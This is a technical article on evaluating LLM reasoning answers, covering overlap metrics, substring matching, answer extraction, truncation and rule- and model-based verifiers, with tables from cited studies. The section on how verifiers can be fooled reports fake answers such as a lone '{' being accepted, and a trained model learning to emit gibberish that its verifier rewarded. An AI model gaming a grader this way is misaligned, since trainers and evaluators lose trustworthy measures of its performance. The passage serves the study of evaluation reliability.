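BERTScore and other embedding metrics should score the subtraction solution more fairly. Although "runs dry" and "will be empty" have no words in common, their vectors should be fairly close. But the faulty copy also benefits. Thirty-seven of its words are identical to those in the reference and appear in nearly the same context. The remaining pair, "16" and "18", are both numbers in the same position in the sentence, so their vectors are also likely to be similar. BERTScore averages over all the words, as ROUGE does, so the error barely lowers the score. BERTScore also failed to separate right answers from wrong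 ones in Wolff and Hulsebos's test on tables.

Embeddings are good at finding text on the same subject. *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a system that looks up old reasoning traces to help a model with new problems. The retrieved traces had high embedding similarity to the new questions, while n-gram overlap fell quickly as n rose from 3 to 20. The researchers had already filtered out traces with much 13-gram overlap, so its absence at that length was by design. Finding text on the same subject in different words is what retrieval needs, but it isn't enough for grading, because a wrong solution to the tank problem is on the same subject as a correct one.

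One of the embedding scores that Golovneva and colleagues designed in *ROSCOE* is based on the single step least like anything in the problem or the gold solution, instead of an average over steps. On GSM8K chains, the best version of this score had a correlation of 0.806 with overall quality, compared with 0.591 for ROUGE-L, and 0.896 with missing steps, compared with 0.730. For arithmetic errors, its correlation was lower than ROUGE-L's, 0.575 against 0.715, although with seven examples this could be chance.

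They also trained the embedding model to recognise errors by giving it correct and damaged chains. On damaged MATH chains, a score comparing the whole chain with the problem had a correlation of 0.078 with the presence of replaced numbers before training and 0.698 after. But on the GSM8K chains, where the errors were real, the trained version's correlation with the experts' quality ratings was 0.097, too small to distinguish from zero.

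Results from other kinds of text are similar. According to Gharsallah and colleagues, a benchmark called TRUE converted 11 datasets, from summaries to dialogue, into a single yes-or-no test of factual consistency. The strongest methods checked whether a source text entails a claim, or generated questions and compared the answers. BERTScore and n-gram overlap scored well below both.

### How much unrelated text scores

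Any two English texts share some words. The explanation of why 221 isn't prime shares nine words with the tank solution, among them "the", "by", "dividing" and "15". This gives it a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.24, only slightly below the 0.26 for the correct subtraction solution.

In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of chance overlap on a large scale. They collected questions and replies from the Reddit forum AskReddit and had five open models of 7 to 10 billion parameters answer each question in under 50 words. They removed questions that any of the models refused, which left 11,528. They scored each answer against the replies to its own question, then reassigned each answer to a different question and scored it against that question's replies.

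| Score (%) | Answers to the right question | Answers to a different question |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 22.2 to 25.1 | 15.2 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 5.4 to 7.2 | 1.5 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 16.7 to 21.8 | 12.3 |
| BERTScore F1 | 85.3 to 86.6 | 84.3 |
| Cosine similarity of whole texts | 28.6 to 29.2 | 4.7 |

The middle column gives the range across the five models, and the last column gives their average. For Mistral 7B, ROUGE-1 was 0.23 with the right question and 0.16 with a different one, so an unrelated answer scored about 70% as high as a real one. Raw BERTScore has an even less informative scale, since it gives unrelated text 84%.

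ROUGE-2 produces fewer chance matches because unrelated texts share fewer two-word sequences than single words. But it also penalizes legitimate rewording more heavily, as with the subtraction solution, which scores 0.03.

Except for cosine similarity, these figures use the best match among all the replies to a question, typically 14. When Krishnappa and colleagues averaged over the replies instead, Mistral's ROUGE-1 fell to 0.083 for real answers and 0.053 for unrelated ones. Using the best match therefore tripled the score of unrelated answers. Writing several reference solutions, so that one of them uses the same method as the response, is an otherwise sensible remedy with the same drawback. The extra references raise the scores of unusual correct solutions, but also those of text that has nothing to do with the problem.

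Cosine similarity separated related from unrelated answers best, but gave all five models nearly the same score. Krishnappa and colleagues suspect the scores are so close because the embedding models' training pulls texts on the same topic close together. The five models may also be similar in quality, since three LLM judges could barely separate them either.

AskReddit questions are matters of opinion with no correct answers, so the study can't show how any of these scores relate to correctness. Its exact numbers also won't apply to reasoning traces, where chance overlap is probably higher because every attempt at a problem repeats that problem's names and numbers.

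Word-overlap scores for newer reasoning models are hard to interpret without a baseline. *ImageNet-Think-250K* (2025) compares reference texts with the output of several models that reason about images. Average ROUGE-1 ranged from 0.43 to 0.53 and average ROUGE-L from 0.21 to 0.26, so the texts shared roughly half their words but far fewer in the same order. Whether a ROUGE-1 of 0.5 is high depends on what a description of a different image would score.

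### Several traces for the same question

Traces that one model writes for the same question can share much of their wording. *Accelerated Test-Time Scaling with Model-Free Speculative Sampling* (2025) measured this for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on the 2024 AIME problems. In a pool of two traces, more than 90% of two-token sequences occurred at least twice. In a pool of 16, up to 97% of two-token sequences and up to 80% of four-token sequences did.

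The measured overlap is much higher than in the tank example, where two correct solutions shared a single two-word sequence, partly because it includes repetition within each trace, which is frequent in traces of several thousand words. The traces also come from one model with one set of habits, and the figures don't separate correct traces from wrong ones. The overlap was measured in order to speed up generation by guessing the next words from earlier traces, which works whether or not those traces reached the right answer. This much shared wording makes overlap scores less reliable for grading, because a wrong trace can share most of its short phrases with a correct one.

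*Beyond High-Entropy Exploration* (2025) separates responses by correctness and measures how many segments with high-confidence next-token predictions recur across them. Across five small models, benchmark accuracy correlated most closely with overlap among correct responses, while overlap among incorrect ones did not correlate with better performance. This correlation is between whole benchmarks, and easy problems alone could produce it, since models solve them more often and perhaps in more uniform ways. The measure also can't be used to grade a new response, because calculating it requires responses already known to be right or wrong.

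Researchers also use overlap to measure how varied a model's attempts are. *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026) takes 64 traces per question and compares all 2,016 pairs, using BLEU for wording and embedding distance for meaning. It reports the average distance multiplied by 100 and warns that this is not a percentage of distinct reasoning strategies. Two traces can use the same method in different words, or be nearly identical except for one decisive step.

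Different models' reasoning can differ in more than wording. In *From Thinking to Output*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 as a reference for DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3 and Kimi-k1.5. An LLM judge rated from 1 to 5 how closely each model followed o1's structure, main points and order. The test was small, with ten questions in each of eight fields, and the reference was probably a summary because OpenAI withholds raw traces. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 2.7 in mathematics and 1.9 in coding, where its most common rating was 1. Liu and colleagues note that it sometimes did well on a task but got a low rating because it had reasoned differently from o1.

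## Finding the final answer in a long response

Because correct solutions can share so little wording, an evaluator might ignore the working and look only for the result. *Substring match* marks a response correct if the reference appears anywhere in it. With the reference "16 minutes", it accepts both the 40-word reply about the tank and the same answer after 2,000 words of working, and it rejects "15 minutes". It would also pass the sentence about *Pride and Prejudice* that failed on F1, because that sentence contains "1813".

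The trouble is that substring match treats every part of a response alike. Take this wrong reply to the tank question:

> Dividing 240 by 15 gives 16 minutes. But nothing drains during the first minute, so I should add one. The answer is 17 minutes.

It contains "16 minutes", so it passes. ROUGE-L recall would give it full marks too.

### How wrong responses come to contain the right answer

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMLENS*, describe the same weakness. Their benchmark has 789 questions about long conversations that mix text and images. They define a substring score but warn that it inflates results when a reasoning trace happens to mention the reference answer, and they rely on an LLM judge for their main results.

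This could easily happen with their questions. In 91 of them, the model must answer "A" or "B" to say which of two periods was longer. The letter "a" occurs in almost any English sentence. If the evaluator also applies SQuAD's clean-up, which deletes the article "a", a reference of "A" becomes an empty string, which every text contains. Another 116 questions follow a preference through four changes. One asks for the user's current favourite hat, and the reference is "baseball cap". A trace that recounts the whole history names all four hats, so it matches the reference whichever hat the model finally chooses.

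Even sound reasoning can name a wrong answer along with the right one. In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked a model who won the 1989 American college basketball championship, and the model wrote in its trace that Michigan beat Seton Hall 80–79. A substring search of that trace would accept either team as the winner.

Models also propose answers and then retract them. In *PhD Knowledge Not Required*, Wu, Lucchetti and colleagues (2025) tested models on 594 word puzzles from a weekly American radio programme. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 gave a wrong answer, immediately retracted it and tried another in 29 responses, compared with 18 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and 3 for o1-mini. In one response, R1 retracted its answers 58 times while looking for a famous American whose name has eight letters, with suggestions including Jesse Jackson, Woodrow Wilson and Eliot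 Ness.

These counts are small for a benchmark of this size, and they don't measure false positives. The retracted answers were wrong, and a substring match gives a false positive only when a model abandons the right answer. But each new answer a model suggests is another chance to match the reference. In 10 other responses, R1 found a good answer, considered wrong alternatives and then returned to it. If it hadn't returned, a search of the trace would still have marked the response correct.

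Wu and colleagues scored the puzzles with a stricter version of substring match, which ignores capitalization and punctuation but requires every phrase of the reference to appear in the model's answer. One puzzle asks for a famous person whose name contains the letters of a European city and lake, and its reference contains both "Lulu Garcia-Navarro" and "Lugano". R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept returning to Lugano without finding the person. Searching their traces for the city alone would have marked both models correct, but requiring the person's name as well prevents this.

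Short numbers are especially likely to match by accident. The repeated subtraction solution to the tank problem lists "180, 165, 150", and a search that compares characters instead of whole words finds the correct answer, "16", inside "165". If the writer then miscounted and answered "17", the response would still pass. Comparing whole words fixes this case, but "16" can also appear as a separate number in an unrelated step.

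A wrong trace is more likely to contain the correct answer by chance when it mentions more values. For example, AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If a wrong trace mentions 200 different numbers in that range, and the correct answer is no more likely than any other number to be among them, the trace has a 20% chance of containing it. The real chance is probably higher, since the trace is an attempt at the same problem and may include some of the right steps.

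These accidents raise measured accuracy in a predictable way. Let a be a model's true accuracy and q the share of its wrong responses that contain the reference. If every correct response contains it too, substring match reports

$$a_{\text{measured}} = a + (1-a)\,q$$

A model that is right half the time and has q = 0.2 appears to be right 60% of the time. A terse model with q = 0 and a true accuracy of 55% would rank below it. Substring match can therefore favour wordy models, whereas token F1 penalises them.

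### Searching only the final answer

One improvement is to remove the trace before searching. Fan and colleagues did this to evaluate CorVer, a method that trains models to be more factual by rewarding sentences whose subject and object often occur together in Wikipedia. They told the models to put their reasoning and final answer in separately marked blocks, and searched only the answer block.

Their rule marks an answer correct if it contains the reference or one of its listed aliases, or if the reference or an alias contains the answer. The second condition helps when the reference is longer than necessary, as when a model answers "Michigan" and the reference is "Michigan Wolverines". But a wrong answer can easily meet it by accident, such as "York" when the reference is "New York".

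To see how much this mattered, they rescored answers to 35,821 questions without the reverse direction. The answers came from three versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct: the original, one trained with an earlier method called FSPO, and one trained with CorVer.

| Version | Two-way accuracy | One-way accuracy | Answers accepted only in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.68% | 36.20% | 457 |
| FSPO | 40.60% | 39.36% | 432 |
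| CorVer | 45.98% | 45.67% | 132 |

The order stayed the same, but CorVer's lead over FSPO grew from 5.38 points to 6.31 because the reverse direction had helped the other two versions more. The effect is small, but it could decide a closer comparison.

Fan and colleagues also compared the two-way rule with an LLM judge on 300 questions. The three versions scored 42.00%, 47.00% and 52.33% under the rule and 44.00%, 47.33% and 54.33% under the judge, differences of only six, one and six answers. These close totals suggest that substring match is much less of a problem when the text is short and contains only the model's answer. They don't prove that the two methods agreed on each answer, because errors can cancel out in the totals.

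Searching the response for the reference can also work well when the reference is a phrase the model is unlikely to write unless it is giving that answer. Some MEMLENS questions have no answer in the conversation, and the model should reply "Insufficient information" to these. A simple search for the standard refusal phrase agreed with human verdicts 95.9% of the time.

### Extracting the answer step by step

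All of this depends on knowing where the final answer is. Some providers return the trace and the answer in separate fields, so the evaluator can read the answer field. When a model returns both as one text, the evaluator has to split it at the marker that ends the reasoning.

Sometimes a response lacks the marker for its final answer. The evaluator can then treat the whole text as the answer, which brings back the false positives, or count the response as unanswered, which may fail a model that solved the problem. Fan and colleagues gave empty answers no credit. During training, they also rewarded CorVer's models for including a complete answer block and penalised them for omitting it. Some of the rise in accuracy after such training could therefore come from better formatting.

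Once the trace is gone, the remaining text may still contain an explanation. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, built an extractor for this when they tested 53 models on 14 kinds of basic arithmetic. They asked each model to put its final answer in `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX command that draws a frame around a result. Their extractor tries four methods in order:

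1. Look for a boxed value.
2. Look for a phrase such as "The answer is".
3. Look in code blocks and other formatted text.
4. Fall back on rules for the particular task, or on the last line.

It also checks that the value it has found isn't merely a copy of the numbers in the question.

The order matters because each method can fail in its own way. All the responses in this table solve the tank problem correctly, but the parser takes the wrong number from each:

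| Response | Rule | Value extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes the drain rate, 15, and later boxes 16 | First box | 15 |
| Boxes 16 and then boxes the same time in seconds | Last box | 960 |
| Writes "the answer is 17", corrects itself and writes "the answer is 16" | First "the answer is" | 17 |
| Gives 16 minutes, then checks that 15 times 16 is 240 | Last number | 240 |

Taking the last box instead of the first would fix the response that boxes the drain rate, but it causes the error in the response that converts to seconds. Srivastava and colleagues' prompt contains a box around the word "answer", and a trace can repeat that instruction, so a parser that takes the first box could return "answer".

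R1's search for the famous American shows that the error with "the answer is" can happen in practice. At the start of the printed excerpt, R1 gives Jesse Jackson as the answer, then counts the letters and rejects the name because it doesn't fit. It later gives other names in nearly the same words. A parser that took the first answer would return the rejected name.

Removing the trace doesn't always remove the rejected candidates, either. For another puzzle, R1's visible answer gave "abseiling" as the probable intended word but "queueing" as the final answer, although R1 had found that "queueing" didn't meet all the conditions. The solution was "daiquiri", but if it had been "abseiling", a substring match on the visible answer would have wrongly marked the response correct.

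Srivastava and colleagues report that their extractor succeeded 98.7% of the time. They gave most models 42,000 problems each, so a 1.3% failure rate would still affect about 546 responses per model. The failures may also be unevenly spread, because some models follow formatting instructions much better than others. The researchers acknowledge that task-specific parsers can introduce bias and must be updated as model outputs change.

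One result shows why it's worth checking the parser whenever a score looks odd. In the main test, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 55.18% of the problems right and scored only 63.49% for following instructions. In a separate test of thinking budgets, it got 92% right with thinking switched off. The two tests may have used different problems or settings, so extraction isn't the only possible explanation, but arithmetic ability alone probably doesn't explain a 37-point gap on basic arithmetic.

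Extraction errors do more damage in training, where the score determines what the model learns. If the extractor can't find any answers, every attempt earns the same reward, so training can't favor the correct ones. The troubleshooting guide in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) lists the extractor among the first things to check when the reward is stuck at zero or when readers can't reproduce an evaluation.

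### Asking a model to find the answer

A language model can handle phrasings that a parser's author didn't foresee. In Ren and colleagues' evaluation, the LLM judge does both the extraction and the grading. Its instructions are to find the final answer first and ignore the intermediate steps. Only the last clearly stated answer counts. If the response gives several inconsistent answers, or keeps changing its answer without settling on one, the judge must mark it wrong. A judge following these instructions would correctly fail the tank reply that ends with "17 minutes".

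Ren and colleagues also give zero to any response that is still longer than 500 words after parsing. The models had instructions to output only the answer, so very long responses were often malfunctions. But the rule would also give zero to a correct answer of 501 words.

In a test of the judge, its verdicts matched those of fixed rules on 93.6% of 12,234 answers whose references had a standard form, such as a number, a date or a letter. The judge accepted another 5.4% that the rules rejected, and rejected the remaining 1.0%, which the rules accepted. Agreement was highest for sums of money and other quantities, at 98.5%, and lowest for putting events in order, at 87.4%, where the judge sometimes gave credit for nearly correct sequences.

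Three of the judge's ten highest-ranked systems, all of which wrote wordy justifications, dropped out of the top ten under the fixed rules. Ren and colleagues conclude that the judge was too lenient, and a comparison with human verdicts supports this. The judge disagreed with people on 31 of 484 answers, and in 29 of those cases it had accepted an answer that people rejected. However, wordy systems would also drop in the ranking if a rigid parser couldn't find correct answers inside their long justifications. The comparison with fixed rules can't show how much of the disagreement came from each cause.

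### When the response stops too early

Evaluators limit how many tokens a model may produce. A reasoning model that reaches the limit stops mid-response, which is called truncation. This often happens before the model writes its final answer, so there is no final answer to extract.

Srivastava and colleagues measured its effect on two reasoning versions of Microsoft's Phi-4 by limiting them to 1,024 tokens:

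| Model | Average tokens, normal limit | Accuracy, normal limit | Accuracy, 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 6,066 | 72.23% | 53.48% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 6,781 | 69.54% | 44.33% |

The standard Phi-4, which isn't trained to write long traces, got 78.92% right with an average of 379 tokens. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the reasoning versions don't adjust how long they think to the difficulty of the problem. In one of their examples, a division problem, the standard model used 47 tokens, while Phi-4-reasoning used 1,456 and checked its work three times.

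A 1,024-token limit would have cut off the division response before the end, although the model had probably found the result much earlier. Accuracy counts a missing answer as wrong, so it can't be used to separate calculation errors from truncated responses, and the drop doesn't mean that the models got worse at arithmetic.

Some of the responses that passed may also have been unfinished. Under the limit, Phi-4-reasoning produced an average of about 1,013.5 tokens, 10.5 below the maximum, so at least 89% of its responses must have come within 100 tokens of the limit. Most of them were therefore probably unfinished, yet 53.48% of all responses counted as correct. Some models state a result and then keep checking it, so the answer may already have been there. The extractor's fallback rules may also have picked up the right number from incomplete working.

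A higher token limit helps but doesn't always solve the problem. On 50 of the radio puzzles, Wu and colleagues found that R1 sometimes reached 32,768 tokens before it finished reasoning. For the two worst puzzles, this happened in 5 of 10 attempts. When they raised the limit to 128,000 tokens, 2 of 10 attempts at each of these puzzles still didn't finish.

Token limits can also favour one side of a comparison. Fan and colleagues allowed every model 1,000 tokens, but CorVer's training had penalised responses longer than 512, so its models had learned to finish early. The original models had not, which could account for some of the improvement. Ren and colleagues gave reasoning models 16,384 tokens and other models 2,048, which makes truncation less likely but lets the reasoning models use much more computation.

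The clearest way to handle truncation is to report it separately. Suppose a model gives 50 correct answers to 100 questions and runs out of tokens on 30. Its accuracy is 50% over all questions and 71% over the ones it finished. Reporting only the 71% would overstate how well the model does, because it is likely to run out of tokens on the hardest questions. But readers who see only the 50% can't tell that a higher limit might help.

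### What remains without the trace

Extraction works best when the final answer is a number, a name or a short phrase, but many questions need a longer reply. *KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 801 questions about medicine, finance and law. The reference answers average 95 tokens and contain 4,467 separate facts in total, or between five and six per answer on average. An evaluator can remove the trace from a response to one of these questions, but the remaining text has no single value to extract.

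Going back to an overlap score would bring back the problems of length and wording. Chen and colleagues compare facts instead. One language model divides the response into short statements. Another decides whether the reference supports each statement, contradicts it or does neither, and then checks each fact in the reference against the response. This gives factual versions of precision and recall:

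$$P_f = \frac{\text{statements that the reference supports}}{\text{all statements in the response}}, \qquad R_f = \frac{\text{reference facts that the response supports}}{\text{all reference facts}}$$

Factual precision and recall have the same form as the precision and recall in token F1, but they count facts instead of words, so wording doesn't matter if the meaning is the same. Length still matters, because a true statement that isn't in the reference lowers factual precision, just as an extra word lowers the precision of an overlap score.

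Chen and colleagues also report the share of statements that contradict the reference. Suppose a response makes ten statements, of which the reference supports five, contradicts one and doesn't mention four. Factual precision is 0.5, but the false claim rate is 0.1, so most of the lost precision comes from additions that don't conflict with the reference. Token F1 would combine the additions and the error into one low score.

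The method has errors of its own. In a check of 100 responses, the step that divides text into statements missed 5.9% of them. On 1,687 judgments about whether one text supported another, the model's verdicts reached an F1 of 83.6% against the majority view of human annotators. (Here F1 measures agreement on labels, not shared words.)

Chen and colleagues tested a group of models, including the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on the same questions in two settings. They asked each question on its own and at the end of a conversation of two to five turns in which the model had written all the earlier replies. Measuring facts and length separately showed that most models were less accurate at the end of a conversation and used more tokens for each correct fact. Either change could lower an overlap score, so a drop in ROUGE-L wouldn't show whether the answers had become less accurate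 or just longer.

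## Checking whether two final answers are equivalent

After extracting a short answer, an evaluator must compare it with the reference. Identical texts are easy to match, but a correct answer to the tank problem could also be "960 seconds", and a correct probability could be "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". Token F1 is 0 in both cases. A *verifier* is a program or model that decides whether two such answers mean the same thing.

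### How a rule-based verifier compares answers

A rule-based verifier applies hand-written rules, usually in three steps:

1. Normalise both answers by removing differences that shouldn't matter, such as spaces, dollar signs and LaTeX layout commands.
2. Parse each one into a number, an expression or a list.
3. Compare the results, using either algebra or a numerical tolerance.

To compare by algebra, the program subtracts one answer from the other and tries to simplify the difference to zero. This works for 1/2 and 0.5, and also for (1 − p²)/3 and (−p² + 1)/3, whatever the value of p. To compare numerically, it accepts an answer x for a reference y if

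$$|x - y| \le \varepsilon\,|y|$$

where ε is the tolerance. A simple verifier that strips units, compares lists in order and sets ε to one in a million would give these verdicts:

| Reference | Model's answer | Correct? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | Yes | Accept |
| 16 minutes | 960 seconds | Yes | Reject |
| 16 minutes | 16 hours | No | Accept |
| 3, 5 (the solutions of x² − 8x + 15 = 0) | 5, 3 | Yes | Reject |
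| 600/7 | 85.71 | Usually | Reject |
| any odd number | it must be odd | Yes | Reject |

Stripping units can make a checker accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. A better program could convert units, but other problems have no general fix. For example, "3, 5" could be the solutions of an equation, which can come in any order, or the coordinates of a point, which can't. The right tolerance also depends on the question. The answer 85.71 differs from 600/7 by about 0.005%, so a checker with a tolerance of 0.1% would accept it, but it would also accept 1958 when the correct year is 1957.

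### When normalisation changes a value

Careless clean-up can make two different answers identical before they are compared. *Learning to Remember* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) tests models that take notes on long texts and later answer questions from those notes. Before computing exact match and F1, its software lowercases each answer and deletes all ASCII punctuation, which turns 3.5 into 35, -4 into 4, and 1/2 into 12.

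The software treats the reference in the same way, so a correct answer of 3.5 still matches, but so does a wrong answer of 35. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can alter decimals and negative numbers. Their version of exact match also ignores word order and repetition, so it treats "from 3 to 5" and "from 5 to 3" as equal. A third score checks whether either answer contains the other, ignoring word boundaries, so "5" matches "3.5".

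One of their benchmarks asks for spending totals such as 171.49, where a misplaced decimal point would be a serious mistake. The damage is limited because their main results come from an LLM judge, which reads the original answers. Replacing punctuation with spaces wouldn't solve the problem, since "3.5" would become "3 5". It is safer to parse the numbers first and clean up only the remaining text.

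### How often the rules are wrong

In this section, precision is the share of accepted answers that are really correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured both for three rule-based verifiers that researchers use in training. They took questions from four mathematics collections and one general science collection, and GPT-4o labelled each answer as right or wrong by comparing it with the reference. For answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, recall was:

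| Verifier | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Precision was at least 0.98 throughout, so nearly all the errors were rejections of correct answers. VERL's recall is probably lower because it mostly matches strings, while the other two interpret LaTeX. The paper's introduction gives average recall in mathematics as 86%. That matches VERL's average, but the average across all three verifiers is about 90%.

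The rejected answers include 45° where the reference had π/4, and n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 where the reference had the number of ways to choose four things from n in combinatorial notation.

If a verifier accepts no wrong answers, measured accuracy is true accuracy multiplied by recall. Suppose two models each get 80% of questions right. If recall is 0.95 for one model and 0.78 for the other, they will appear to score 76% and 62%. Recall can differ like this because models format their answers differently. Huang and colleagues also found that recall was lower for reasoning models than for weaker ones. They suggest that stronger models solve harder questions, whose answers are harder to verify. A rule-based verifier could therefore understate a real improvement.

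*General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure. Of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, a rule-based verifier built on Math-Verify accepted only 22.2%, while the paper's own model-based verifier accepted 78.7%. The rule-based verifier did worst on lists and free text. It failed to match "4.9 N·m" with "4.9 J", although the two units are equal, and it rejected a full sentence that gave two correct pressures. Even multiple-choice answers could fail if the model wrote out the option instead of its letter.

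This comparison favours the model-based verifier, because Ma and colleagues had trained it on Gemini's own verdicts. The sample also contained no answers that Gemini had judged wrong, so a verifier that accepted everything would have scored 100%. Math-Verify's score also varies between tests. It was 22.2% here, but its recall was 47% on science questions that Huang and colleagues took from a collection built by Ma and colleagues. Huang and colleagues used answers from different models and labels from different judges.

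### What the rules miss

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) generated answers to mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and kept the 226,000 that a program called Prime Verifier had marked wrong. Two language models then checked each one against the reference answer, and both considered 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. The researchers read 200 of those 87,000 and disagreed with only one. The true share could be higher, since an answer counted as correct only if both models accepted it.

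The paper's abstract describes the 38% as a share of all responses, but it is a share of the rejected ones, which is a large difference. If a verifier accepts 800 of 1,000 answers, all of them correct, and 38.5% of the 200 it rejects are also correct, there are 877 correct answers in total. Its recall is then 91%, in line with the results of Huang and colleagues in mathematics.

Xu and colleagues sorted the missed answers into seven classes and 31 subclasses. These are examples from each class:

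| Class | Reference | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Formatting | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Equivalent expressions | 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 |
| Form of a number | 6 1/64 | 6.015625 |
| Sets and lists | (6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5) | (9,3), (6,3), (54,5), (9,5) |
| Symbols | α, β | a, b |

Language was the most common cause, followed by formatting and notation. The list even includes (1 − p²)/3 and (−p² + 1)/3, which an algebra program should be able to match once it has parsed them. Some of the other examples are debatable. One treats 1.3% as equivalent to 1.27%, which would be wrong if the question asked for two decimal places.

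### When the answers are more complex

The evidence so far suggests that rule-based verifiers are strict but safe, but this may not hold for longer mathematical answers. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) studied problems whose answers are equations, matrices, sets and similar objects. They sampled 100 answers that Math-Verify accepted and an LLM judge, OpenAI's o3, rejected, and 100 that o3 accepted and Math-Verify rejected. Two people labelled each answer, and the team kept the 168 on which both labels agreed.

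The judge was right in 94.05% of these disagreements and Math-Verify in 5.95%. The figures add up to 100% because exactly one of two opposite verdicts is right. They don't measure either verifier's overall accuracy, since the sample excludes every case on which the two agreed.

The precision and recall that Aggarwal and colleagues report imply that Math-Verify accepted 93 of the 168 answers, and that people considered 88 of those 93 wrong. So it does accept wrong answers when they are complicated enough, though we can't tell from this sample how often. The paper doesn't explain these cases, and the three examples it prints are all correct answers that Math-Verify rejected.

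One of those examples is the answer "−4in" for the reference "−4ni", which used a LaTeX command to print the i upright. Aggarwal and colleagues blame both the order of the letters and the command. The command is the more likely cause, because algebra software normally ignores the order of multiplication. Parsing errors may explain many apparent failures of algebra.

### Asking a model to compare the answers

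A language model can recognise that "odd" and "any odd number of participants" mean the same thing without a special rule. It needs the question, the reference answer and the extracted answer. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o all three, asked it to explain step by step whether the answers were equivalent, and told it that it didn't need to answer the question itself. The question often determines whether order, units or rounding affect correctness, but the researchers left it out for some smaller verifiers to stop them from overthinking.

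In the test by Aggarwal and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, a general model with 4 billion parameters, agreed with people on 92.3% of the disputed cases. The larger GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 95.2%, and the specialised verifier from *General-Reasoner*, with 1.5 billion parameters, agreed on 82.7%.

Very small models can do worse than rules on easy answers. On the MATH collection, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model had a recall of 0.78, compared with 0.95 for Math-Verify. Huang and colleagues therefore used the rules to check every answer and the model to recheck only those the rules rejected. This raised recall to 0.976, with precision at 0.992. TinyV, the small verifier that Xu and colleagues trained, works in the same way and increased the resources needed for training by about 6%. But this arrangement can't correct the false acceptances that Aggarwal and colleagues found, because the model doesn't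 recheck answers the rules have accepted.

A model's equivalence judgments can also be inconsistent. Aggarwal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B compare eight answers to the same problem in pairs. Sometimes it judged the first answer equivalent to the second and the second to the third, but not the first to the third. They used the other comparisons to correct these inconsistencies, and kept a problem only if at least five of the eight answers matched.

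The choice between string matching and a judge can decide which system looks better. Zhang and colleagues scored their note-taking system, UMA, and an earlier one called Mem-α on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents:

| System | Exact match | Token F1 | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMA | 48.4% | 65.4% | 76.6% |
| Mem-α | 0.0% | 8.5% | 79.7% |

UMA leads Mem-α by 57 points on F1 but trails it by three on the judge's verdicts. The likely reason is again wordiness, since Mem-α probably added explanations to its answers.

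### How a verifier can be fooled

A model used to check answers may accept nonsense that a rule-based checker would reject as unparseable. Huang and colleagues took 471 problems and replaced the answers with 13 kinds of fake, including a lone "{", meaningless text, and phrases asserting that the answer was correct. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted 44.4% of the empty symbols and 77.9% of the fakes in a category called "answer explanation". The general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B accepted at most 1.3% of each of the six main kinds. But size alone didn't prevent these errors, since the mathematical version of the 72-billion-parameter model accepted 37.8% of the "answer explanation" fakes.

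The verifier xVerify resisted almost all of these attacks. It gives a verdict directly, whereas the more vulnerable models write out their reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that a misleading answer can steer this reasoning.

A model that is rewarded during training for an answer like "{" will learn to repeat it, though few models would submit such an answer in an ordinary evaluation. Huang and colleagues saw this happen with a verifier they had trained themselves. Training had raised the verifier's recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 on ordinary answers that Math-Verify had rejected. But after about 450 steps of its own training, the model being graded had learned to output single symbols and gibberish. The verifier's rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same model fell.

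Aggarwal and colleagues saw a similar gap between verifiers' test results and their results in training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on their complex answers with three different verifiers. The model's average score across several benchmarks rose from 13.3 to 31.8 with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier and to 16.3 with Math-Verify. It fell to 9.5 with the *General-Reasoner* verifier, which had agreed with people on 82.7% of the disputed cases. The choice of verifier mattered much less on a dataset with simpler, mostly numerical answers, where all three led to scores between 28.7 and 30.5.

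### Whether the judge should see the trace

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested whether the extra information in a reasoning trace helps a judge. They gave judges a question and a model's answer, either alone or with the trace that had led to it. The judges had no reference answer. They had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, without reasoning first.

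These are the results for 500 Google searches from the Natural Questions collection. Agreement is the share of verdicts that matched the true label.

| Judge | Author of answer and trace | Accepted, no trace | Accepted, with trace | Agreement, no trace | Agreement, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 88.0% | 58.2% | 33.2% |
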